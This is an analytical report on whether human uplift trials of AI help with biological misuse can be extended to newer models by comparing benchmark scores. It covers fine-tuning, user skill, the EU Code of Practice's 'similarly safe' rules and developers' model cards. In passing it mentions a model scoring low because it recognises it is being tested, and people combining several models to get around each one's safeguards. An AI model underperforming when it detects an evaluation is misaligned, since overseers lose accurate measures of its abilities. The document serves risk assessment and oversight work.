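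Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, may be easier to convey by demonstration than by text. This would explain why both groups preferred YouTube. It also suggests that video, or a system that watches the user work, could matter more than still images. The extra input can also mislead people. In the Los Alamos pilot, ChatGPT told participants to press a red button that didn't exist. A model that interprets visual input less accurately than its users assume could lower uplift, in which case a bridging argument would overestimate the risk.

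### Fine-tuning of open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its score at release may understate what it can do later. Suppose R is a closed model that scored 65, and trial participants used it as it was. N is an open-weight model that scores 63 at release and 74 after someone trains it on virology papers. N passes the comparison at release because it scores lower than R, but that result is wrong once the extra training is finished. The elicitation premise no longer holds, and the error is again a false pass.

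OpenAI anticipated this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model in biology before comparing it with o3. It sensibly did not do the same to o3, because attackers could download the weights of gpt-oss but not those of o3. Still, such a test covers only the data and training methods the developer thought of, and later attackers may have better ones. None of the trials described so far gave participants a model they could retrain, so there is no direct measurement of how much uplift retraining adds.

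Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, which makes a model more useful to an attacker without teaching it anything. In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero. If N refuses more often than R under such scoring, the comparison can pass because of refusals that someone could later train away.

Testing a version without safeguards avoids most of this, but that version may differ from the released model in other ways. Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards for most of its work with human testers. It suspects that some of the weaknesses the testers found, including overconfident plans, were more pronounced in that version than in the released model. If so, the tests made Mythos 5.1 look less helpful than it is.

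### What matched testing costs

One reply is that careless testing is at fault and that strong, matched elicitation would restore the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computing budget, and comparing generations of models over a wide shared range of budgets. The curve shows what both a well-funded group and someone with little money could achieve. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when given more computing.

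This would correct many of the errors above, but it would be expensive. A benchmark of 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, would use 5 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the announcement of Mythos 5.1's successor, gives starting prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, the benchmark would cost between $40,000 and $200,000 for one model, and double that for R and N together if R cost the same. Ten benchmarks would cost between $0.8 million and $4 million for both models, compared with $1.9 million for the whole Active Site trial. Developers pay less than list price for their own models, and one long run also shows what the score would have been at every smaller budget. Even so, the tests would lose much of the cost advantage that made them attractive.

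AISI points out that setting the token budget too high wastes money on tokens that achieve nothing. The right level is also hard to know in advance. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, the model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

Good prompts and suitable tools require skilled people, not just money. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of models remains error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of using them. A model may also score low because it recognises that it is being tested.

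Outsiders can check whether a test's elicitation matches how a model will be used or misused only if developers publish the set-up. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports with the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for elicitation that matches both likely misusers and expected use. It found no mention of elicitation methods for five of the companies. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 named several methods but did not specify which tests had used each one. Even detailed reports can be hard to compare. For Opus 5, Anthropic published the highest biology score from several versions of the model, whereas for Mythos 5.1 it ran the novel-weapons tests only on the final version. Comparing those figures directly would slightly bias the result towards finding Mythos 5.1 no more capable than Opus 5.

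Applying strong elicitation to both models creates another problem. Better prompts and tools raise R's score above anything the trial's participants got out of R, which makes it easier for N to stay below that score. The cautious rule is to score R as the participants used it and N as its most capable likely users will use it. Few new models would pass under this rule. In the example with search and code execution, N would fail by 15 points, and even R would fail by 13 if given the same tools.

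## Changes in users and in the comparison group

A trial's conclusion can stop being true even for the model used in the trial, the reference model R. Uplift depends partly on how well people use R and on what they could do without it, and both can change while R stays the same. A developer who applies the bridging argument to R a year later will miss these changes, because comparing R with itself will always show that its scores are no higher.

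### Uplift and absolute risk

Suppose another team repeats the invented trial of 800 people with the same model on two later dates. By the first date, people have learned to ask better questions. By the second, free search engines and chatbots have also improved, and the comparison group can use them.

| | Without R | With R | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 10% | 13% | 3 points | 1.3 |
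| More skilled users | 10% | 21% | 11 points | 2.1 |
| More skilled users and better free tools | 20% | 23% | 3 points | 1.15 |

More skilled users are enough to take R over the 10-point threshold. Once the free tools improve as well, uplift returns to 3 points and the ratio is lower than in the original trial. But 230 of every 1,000 people who attempt the task with R now finish, up from 130, and someone who tracked only uplift would miss this increase.

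The two figures suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to withhold R needs to know the uplift, since one in five people would now finish without R. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against biological attacks needs the absolute success rate and an estimate of how many people will try.

### Interviews with people who run trials

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues report interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They approached 53 people, whom they found through published studies and interviewees' suggestions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies were on biology. Two researchers coded each transcript independently, and the team grouped the results into nine challenges and nine kinds of solution.

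They also judged which kind of validity each challenge threatens. Construct validity is whether a study measures what its organisers intend, internal validity is whether AI caused the difference between the groups, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings and times. Five of the challenges bear on how long a result lasts:

| Challenge | Validity at risk | Suggested solutions |
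|---|---|---|
| The AI system changes during the study | Construct, internal | Fixed, clearly labelled model versions |
| AI becomes part of the tools that the comparison group would normally use | Construct | Shared conventions for comparison groups |
| People differ in their skill with AI, and the skill grows | Internal, external | Measure skill, train participants, balance the groups by experience |
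| People in the comparison group use AI, or pick up ideas from those who do | Internal | Block AI sites, keep the groups apart, let people admit cheating without penalty |
| Decision-makers apply results to later models and dates | External | Standard tasks, fixed model versions, staged product releases that serve as natural experiments |

Of the nine challenges, the team considered only one, changes to the AI system, to be specific to language models. An update can change a model's uplift without changing its name. One interviewee had planned an experiment around public models that could run code, then found that the same model refused far more often after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

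Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI for a task now and how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, with more practice. A trial measures the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second.

The solutions are expert opinion, and Paskov and colleagues present their mapping as illustrative. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Fixed model versions would solve only part of the problem, because the users and the free alternatives could still change. Training participants makes their skills more alike at the time of the trial, but it doesn't show what people will be able to do two years later.

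### How much skill with AI matters

Trials so far provide little evidence on whether users' earlier experience with language models changes the effect of AI access. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture in the Active Site trial and found no clear sign that it did (P = 0.12). But the analysis was exploratory and covered a single task, and all participants had received the same four hours of training, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

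After eight weeks of practice, participants with models were less convinced that the models were helping them than they had been in the second week. Over the same period, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some skills may also be easier to learn than others. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) studied data science students. Demonstrations and extra time led the students to write clearer prompts, but they still found it hard to evaluate the AI's output. Students with more technical experience did better on the homework, gave the AI clearer context and broke problems into parts. If biology is similar, novices could quickly learn to get more out of a model but would still miss many of its errors until they knew more biology.

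An uplift trial could test whether skill with AI affects the results by adding a third group, made up of biology novices who are already expert AI users. If this group did much better than ordinary novices with the same model, the trial's upper bound on uplift would probably become too low as more people learned those skills.

### An internet without AI

Hong and colleagues blocked their internet group from using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues had theirs use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. Both teams therefore compared AI with a version of the internet that few people will use as AI becomes part of ordinary search.

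Blocking AI for the comparison group makes the comparison less realistic but more stable. If that group could use whatever AI models were free at the time, each trial might show a small uplift while the success rate with AI kept rising. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Blocking AI avoids most of it, although the rest of the internet also changes, for instance as people publish pages they wrote with AI.

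A trial without AI in the comparison group can't show how much more a new model helps than free ones do. A trial could compare the new model with both no AI and free models by giving each to a separate group. With groups of the same size, it would need 50% more participants than a trial with two groups.

### People who use several models

Zhang and colleagues studied how well novices perform on-screen biology tasks when they can choose among several models. They recruited 57 novices and used eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. The ten participants with no scientific or technical background answered the shorter questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with or without AI.

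People with AI could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, including Claude Opus 4 from the halfway point. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without AI and 0.222 for experts using the internet. The exception was a long virology task (0.534 with AI and 0.582 without). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, so participants didn't have to search for it, and AI may have helped most with that search.

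No group was limited to one model, so the study can't show how much having a choice of models added. Most participants with AI (83%) tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

A second model can help even if it is weaker overall. In the earlier paired comparison, R answered 140 of 200 questions correctly, and N, which scored lower, correctly answered 10 that R got wrong. A user with both models who always recognised the better answer would get 150 right, or 75%, compared with 70% using R alone. If the models disagreed on 40 questions instead of 24, the figure would be 79%. N scores lower than R in both cases, so N would pass under a bridging argument based on the two scores.

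Novices can't always recognise the better answer, so these figures are upper limits. But when two models disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong, which they couldn't tell from a single confident answer. If one model refuses a question, someone with several models can also ask another. Zhang and colleagues point out that single-model trials don't account for people who combine models to get around each one's safeguards.

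Comparing two single models may therefore not show what a person with several models can do. Participants in the Active Site trial had models from three companies, and users of a new model will also have newer models from those companies. A developer could better reflect this by comparing the set of models from the trial with the set now available, counting a question as solved if any model in the set solves it. This method would usually overstate what novices achieve, for the reason just given. It would also make a release harder to clear when only competitors' models had improved, so the developer should report separately how much its own model adds to the set.

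### METR's developer trial and its follow-up

In software development, researchers have revisited a trial's conclusion with newer tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

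Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Becker and colleagues attributed the slowdown partly to unreliable AI output and partly to the setting, because the projects were large and the developers already knew them well. They warned that future models might speed up the same developers.

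In August 2025, METR began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). A rough calculation that treats the original result and the returning developers' result as independent puts the probability of so large a gap by chance at about 2%. Something had probably changed, but there were several candidates:

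| Change from the first study | Probable effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Better AI tools | Larger saving, according to METR |
| More practice with AI | Unknown, because the tools improved at the same time |
| New developers and more varied projects | Unknown |
| Developers unwilling to work without AI stayed away | Saving looks too small |
| Developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI | Saving looks too small |
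| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Saving probably looks too small, because fewer people would accept working without AI |
| Some developers ran several AI agents at once | Time is harder to measure |

METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it bases this largely on conversations with them and considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

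The first trial gives some reason to attribute the change more to the tools than to practice. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But the developers who returned had months of further practice, some of it with newer agents that take different skills to use well.

Surveys don't resolve this either. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and people who had used AI tools for longer gave higher answers. Both the tools and the workers' experience changed over that year, and METR doubts that people can estimate such effects accurately. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

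Newer models scored higher on coding tests, so a bridging argument wouldn't have extended the 2025 slowdown to the later tools. But the follow-up shows that a trial is hard to update once people depend on AI. If novices become as reluctant as these developers to work without AI, an internet-only group will increasingly consist of people who expect little from AI. People who are used to AI may also do worse when they have to work without it, which would raise measured uplift even if people with AI did no better.

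Active Site will face a similar problem if it repeats its laboratory trial. New recruits will probably have more experience with chatbots than the 2025 participants did, so a higher success rate with 2026 models could be due to the models or to the participants' experience. Giving the mid-2025 models to an additional group would help separate these effects, if the suppliers still offer them.

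## The argument in regulation and company safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), includes a version of the bridging argument. It excuses a developer from some outside checks if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

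An uplift trial is at most one part of the risk assessment that the Code requires. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify its large-scale risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code lists human uplift studies as an example method for the analysis, alongside question sets and simulated attacks, but doesn't require them, so a developer can complete the process without a trial.

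A model can therefore be "safe" here without having low uplift. A reference model R could be capable of helping novices a great deal and still pose an acceptable risk because its classifiers block dangerous requests. A new model N with the same abilities but weaker classifiers would not be similarly safe, so the comparison has to include safeguards as well as scores.

### Which models can serve as the reference

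Appendix 2.1 of the Code sets three criteria for a "safe reference model":

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, the developer must have completed the full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received its report.
2. The signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
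3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its own o3 would meet this criterion. Its comparison with other companies' open-weight models might not, because downloading the weights doesn't show how a company trained the model.

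A model released before July 2025 can qualify even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. o3 and Claude Opus 4 both meet the date requirement and were available from the start of the Active Site trial. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received later, came out after the cutoff and need the full assessment.

Without this exception, there would have been no reference models at first, because no model could have completed the process before the process existed. The older models had also been in public use without a known catastrophe, though this is weak evidence of their safety if few people attempt such attacks and an attempt takes a long time. But the exception allows a comparison to start from a model whose risk nobody has found acceptable by the Code's standards. This should matter less for the strongest new models, which score well above those of mid-2025, than for small,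 cheap models that only just reach the mid-2025 level.

### The three conditions for the new model

Appendix 2.2 then sets the conditions N must meet to count as similarly safe. They apply to each risk separately, so N could meet them for biology but not for hacking.

1. After identifying N's risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen than with R.
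2. N's scores on all relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are no higher than R's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that N is riskier.

When applying the condition on scores, a developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about R. The Code gives no number for either the minor increases or the margin.

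Suppose R scores 70% and N scores 72% on a test of 200 questions, and their results differ on 24 of them. One developer might call the scores equal, because chance could easily explain a gap of 2 points. Another might say that N fails, because the data are compatible with a real gain of about 6 points. The safety margin supports the stricter interpretation, since it counts uncertainty against the new model. A developer could still argue that a 6-point gain is minor, but to show this it would have to know how much risk each point adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

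The condition on known differences covers more than test scores. If N accepts images and R doesn't, the developer has to consider that difference even if every test is text-based. But if both models accept images and N interprets them better, a developer that runs only text-based tests might never find out.

### How the conditions match the premises

The table compares the Code's requirements with the five premises of the bridging argument.

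| Premise | Requirement | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The trial supports an upper bound | R's risks are acceptable, or R predates the Code | Whether anyone ran a trial, and what effects it ruled out |
| Score sufficiency | Relevant benchmarks, and no known difference that materially increases risk | Which benchmarks are relevant, and abilities nobody has tested |
| Monotonicity | None | Whether a weaker model could help people more |
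| Comparable elicitation | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely attackers and expected use | How people used R in any earlier trial |
| Matching users and resources | No materially different scenario, and no known increase in risk from tools or distribution | Users' skill with AI, and what they could do without the model |

The Code covers elicitation in the most detail. Developers have to put as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as attackers could, and test the model with the tools it will have in use. They also have to compare individual model versions, and the Code counts the same model with different tools as different versions. A developer that tested N without search and then released it with search would break these rules.

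The rules don't require the developer to score R the way trial participants used it, so strong elicitation of R can still make it easier for N to pass.

The Code comes close to assuming monotonicity. It lists the fact that a risk "increases with model capabilities" among the features that contribute to a large-scale risk, and nothing in Appendix 2 requires evidence that this holds for the models in question. A known difference in behaviour could still disqualify a weaker model, but the developer would have to recognise that the difference raises the risk, which isn't always obvious. For example, the Code lists unreliability and a tendency to invent facts as sources of risk, which makes sense for accidents, but in biological misuse a model that invents fewer facts would usually be more helpful to an attacker.

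Users are harder to cover. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), the research organisation GovAI notes that evaluations have mostly considered the ordinary public version of a model and have less consistently considered trusted access programmes, which give selected users a different form of access. A trial with novices provides little evidence about uplift for professional biologists in such a programme, even if the model is the same.

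### What similarly safe status changes

A developer whose model qualifies still has to identify its risks, monitor it after release and report to the AI Office. The report has to justify both the choice of R and the claim that N is similarly safe. But the Code excuses the developer from four other duties:

- having independent evaluators test N for that risk before release;
- giving independent evaluators free access to N afterwards;
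- sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, if N qualifies for every risk the developer identified;
- publishing a summary of the report on N.

In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, describes the clause as broad and as one of the features that keep the Code focused on the frontier. This is a reasonable aim, because qualified evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on models with new abilities. But outside evaluators are also the people most likely to find an ability that the developer's benchmarks missed, so a developer that claims similarity removes one of the main checks on that claim.

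### Drift and the six-month rule

The criteria for reference models could prevent small gains from adding up over several generations. Suppose R scores 70, N₁ scores 73 and passes as similarly safe, and the next model, N₂, scores 76. If N₁ can be the reference, N₂ passes too, even though it scores 6 points higher than R.

Whether N₁ can be the reference depends on what counts as completing the full assessment. The Code requires this assessment before every release, so a developer could argue that N₁ completed it in a shortened form. But another clause describes similarly safe models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process, and the developer may have to complete those parts later. This suggests that N₁ hasn't completed the full assessment, which seems the better interpretation. The developer would then have to compare N₂ with R, and N₂ would fail unless 6 points also counts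 as minor.

N₂ could become a reference model after a full assessment, which doesn't require a new human trial. The Code allows developers to reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and a developer could decide that these include the trial of R. If the developer then finds N₂'s risks acceptable, later models only have to match a score of 76, although nobody has measured uplift from a model that scores above 70. Each full assessment requires new tests, a search for outside evaluators and a report to the AI Office, so it involves much more scrutiny than a benchmark comparison. Requiring these assessments limits how far models can drift from the last one, but they could still move further and further from the last human trial.

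A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if a larger trial finds that R gives far more uplift than previously thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference for N or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. N can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer determines that the risk is unacceptable and so has to restrict N, withdraw it or add safeguards. But the developer may not be able to determine whether the risk is unacceptable until it has done the missing work, and six months is a long time given how quickly developers replace frontier models.

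A separate duty may apply sooner. Developers have to update their report on a model within a "reasonable" time if its justification no longer holds. The listed grounds include a serious incident involving a "similar model". The Code defines "similar model" to include reference models, so an incident with R can require an updated report on N.

### METR's opposite presumption

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that companies can adapt for their own policies. METR says the template may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't necessarily reflect METR's view of a good framework. The template includes the rules on similarly safe models almost unchanged, but its section on biological and chemical weapons uses scores in the opposite way.

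The template defines a risk tier for models whose guidance "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts trying to make or use a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions in case those models had reached an equivalent level. Any model that scores similarly to these three on biological tests is presumed to be in the tier unless other evidence, such as a laboratory uplift trial, indicates otherwise.

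A developer with no trial therefore has to apply the tier's safeguards, which include monitoring, identity checks for advanced use, and keeping the weights private. Tests at their ceiling also lead to more caution, because a weaker model that reaches the ceiling gets the same treatment as a stronger one. The drawback is that developers may restrict models that add little uplift. METR cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm.

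The two rules treat Claude Opus 4 differently. It is old enough to be a reference model under the Code, but under METR's template its scores indicate danger. The rules are compatible because the Code's concerns risk with safeguards in place, while METR's concerns what the model could do without them. A new model with the same scores could be similarly safe as long as its safeguards were at least as good as Opus 4's.

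The template doesn't specify what result would overturn the presumption. The Active Site trial, published six months later, included Opus 4 and detected no clear uplift. But it couldn't rule out that models double a novice's success rate on a typical task, and many people would call a doubling significant. Because a developer might still cite the trial as evidence that models with such scores don't belong in the tier, the template would need to state how large an effect a trial has to rule out. Even then, a developer would need a bridging argument to apply the trial's result to a later model.

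### What triggers a new assessment

METR's template suggests lighter tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each stage of further training, and before developers give the model new tools or let more teams use it. It requires a full assessment before release and after any material change in the model's abilities or in the assumptions behind the earlier conclusion.

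The Code likewise lets developers choose the points for lighter tests but fixes several triggers for further work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it, so these apply to them in addition to anything in their own frameworks:

| Event | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Full assessment, reusing earlier parts that are still appropriate |
| Material change in the model, such as further training, new tools or more computing per answer | New assessment and updated report, before release if the change is deliberate |
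| Material change in how people use the model | New assessment and updated report within a reasonable time |
| New evidence that earlier tests don't apply to real conditions | New assessment and updated report within a reasonable time |
| Six months since the last report, for the developer's most capable models | New assessment and updated report, with exceptions |
| Twelve months | Review of the developer's safety framework |

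The second, third and fourth events count only if they materially undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. None of the six events requires a new human trial.

The six-month deadline is the closest thing to an expiry date, but it doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its tools and distribution) are unchanged. Uplift can still rise as people get better at using the model. The developer would then have to notice the rise and decide it was material, with no fixed date for checking.

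Companies' own frameworks have mostly been too vague to fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 51%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

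Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A bridging argument therefore often lacks a defined threshold T, so even an excellent trial of R couldn't establish that uplift was below T. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

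Vague wording has legal consequences too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company probably couldn't violate a promise to repeat trials "as appropriate", although it could clearly violate a promise to run a new one every year.

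### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the Code.

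The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. According to Mondaq, the topics of the safety requests included independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Similarly safe status reduces a developer's duties in both areas, so a developer that relied on it would probably have had to explain why it did so. The Commission hasn't named the recipients.

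It is unclear how often developers have used Appendix 2. They have to justify its use to the AI Office, but don't have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model. A developer could therefore rely on the rule without the public finding out.

The Office has taken a stricter view of arguments from marginal risk, which hold that a model adds little to what is already available. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), which describes the Office's report on a July meeting with signatories, companies may use clauses based on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The restriction matters because several companies measure risk relative to competitors, as Stelling and colleagues found, and this could lead them all to lower their standards together. At the same meeting,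 the Office explained that data on how people use a model can inform its risk assessment. Such data might show that users have become more skilled since a trial.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Safety incidents could also matter under Appendix 2 if they gave reasonable grounds to doubt that a reference model's risks are acceptable.

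Access to information may not be enough for effective oversight. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office has to enforce rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says that nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories of the Code, which requires them to record key decisions in their risk assessments and give these records to the Office on request. But the public doesn't see the records, and the Office has to know what to ask for.

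GovAI found a related problem in biology, where developers use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. If that format included the trial's conditions and the interval around its result, the Office could check whether a trial of R had ruled out a given level of uplift before accepting a comparison with R.

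## Release decisions and public claims that relied on earlier trials

Developers applied the conclusions of earlier trials to new models well before the Code set rules for doing so. The new model (N) can be weaker than the model people used in the trial (R), about as capable, or stronger. Applying the trial's conclusions to the new model gets harder to defend in that order.

### From large Llama models to small ones

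In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models that included two small text-only models for phones and similar devices, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The model card for both, *Llama-3.2-1B*, contains an unusually explicit bridging argument. Meta had run uplift tests on chemical and biological weapons with the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the previous generation. It called the two small models "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1 and concluded that "such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models".

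In the trial described in Meta's paper on Llama 3, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift and considered the risk low. It didn't publish the size of the effect or an interval around it, so outsiders can't tell how large an uplift the trial ruled out, for the large models or the small ones.

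The card compares the small models with Llama 3.1 8B on a range of general tests, including these:

| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 27.2 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| TLDR9+ (summarising) | 16.8 | 19.0 | 17.2 |

Meta doesn't list the 8B model among those in the trial, so the table leaves out the reference models. Including their scores would have helped Meta's case. According to Meta's Llama 3.1 model card, the 70B model scored 83.6 on MMLU and the 405B model scored 87.3. The new 3B model scored about 20 points below the 70B model.

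None of the tests in the card deals with laboratory work. GPQA is perhaps the most relevant, but its questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The 3B and 8B models scored not far above that floor, and scores near the floor distinguish models as poorly as scores near the ceiling. The 3B model also did better than the 8B at summarising. Nobody would demand a new uplift trial because of that, but a rule that N may score no higher on *any* test would require one.

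Even so, this is probably the strongest real example of a bridging argument. Meta trained the small models partly to reproduce the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so the small models are unlikely to have abilities the larger ones lack. With a gap of 20 points or more, monotonicity would have to fail badly for the small models to help novices more than the large ones did. The weakest premise is the upper bound on uplift, because the trial reported only a null result.

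Meta made the same inference about hacking, but with less certainty. It "broadly" believed that the results of an uplift study of the 405B model applied to the small models too.

Llama 3.2 also included two larger models, 11B and 90B, that accept images. The trial couldn't show how much image input would help an attacker. Meta reports in the card for these models that it ran additional targeted evaluations and found that image understanding was unlikely to have increased scientific capability compared with Llama 3.1. Meta was right to test the new ability separately, but a test of the model's own scientific capability may miss how much image input helps a novice.

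### New trials and borrowed conclusions at Anthropic

Anthropic has run more published uplift trials than any other developer, but it still relies on bridging arguments. Its system cards distinguish two levels of concern about biological weapons. At the basic level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. The advanced level used to mean that a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By June 2026 it meant a model could substitute for the few specialists who can develop a novel weapon.

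These five releases show how the evidence has varied:

| Model | New work with people | Main basis for the conclusion about the advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virology protocol trial | The trial, expert red-teaming and automated tests |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virology protocol trial and creative biology trial | The trials and expert red-teaming |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Virology protocol trial and attack-scenario trial | The trials and experts' assessments |
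| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | None | Automated tests and comparison with Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Human testers, mostly using an earlier version | Automated tests and the testers' findings |

Red-teaming here means that experts question a model at length to find out what dangerous help it can give.

Anthropic has used bridging arguments even when it ran a new trial. Because trials take longer than automated tests, it ran the Opus 4.5 trial on an earlier version of the model, without safeguards. It then relied on automated scores to conclude that this version "performed equivalently to the released model". For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again used an earlier version in its human trial, and made the slightly weaker claim that this version had "comparable risk-relevant capabilities".

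Two versions from the same training run should differ much less than two model generations, so applying a trial's conclusions from the earlier version to the released one is fairly safe. But outsiders can't check how much the versions differ, because Anthropic publishes only the highest score that any version achieved on each test. If the earlier version scored 0.40 on a test and the released one scored 0.48, the card would show only 0.48.

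The tests have also become less informative. By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated tests for the advanced level "largely saturated", meaning they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Some could still have shown a difference between versions. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a later version could score much higher, although there was little room for improvement on one of the long virology tasks, where it scored 0.9.

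#### What the Opus 4.5 trial added

In the protocol trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures, compared with 0.498 and 8.4 for people using Opus 4. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 did as well as or slightly better than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 across its biology tests, so a developer looking only at those tests might have expected little change in uplift.

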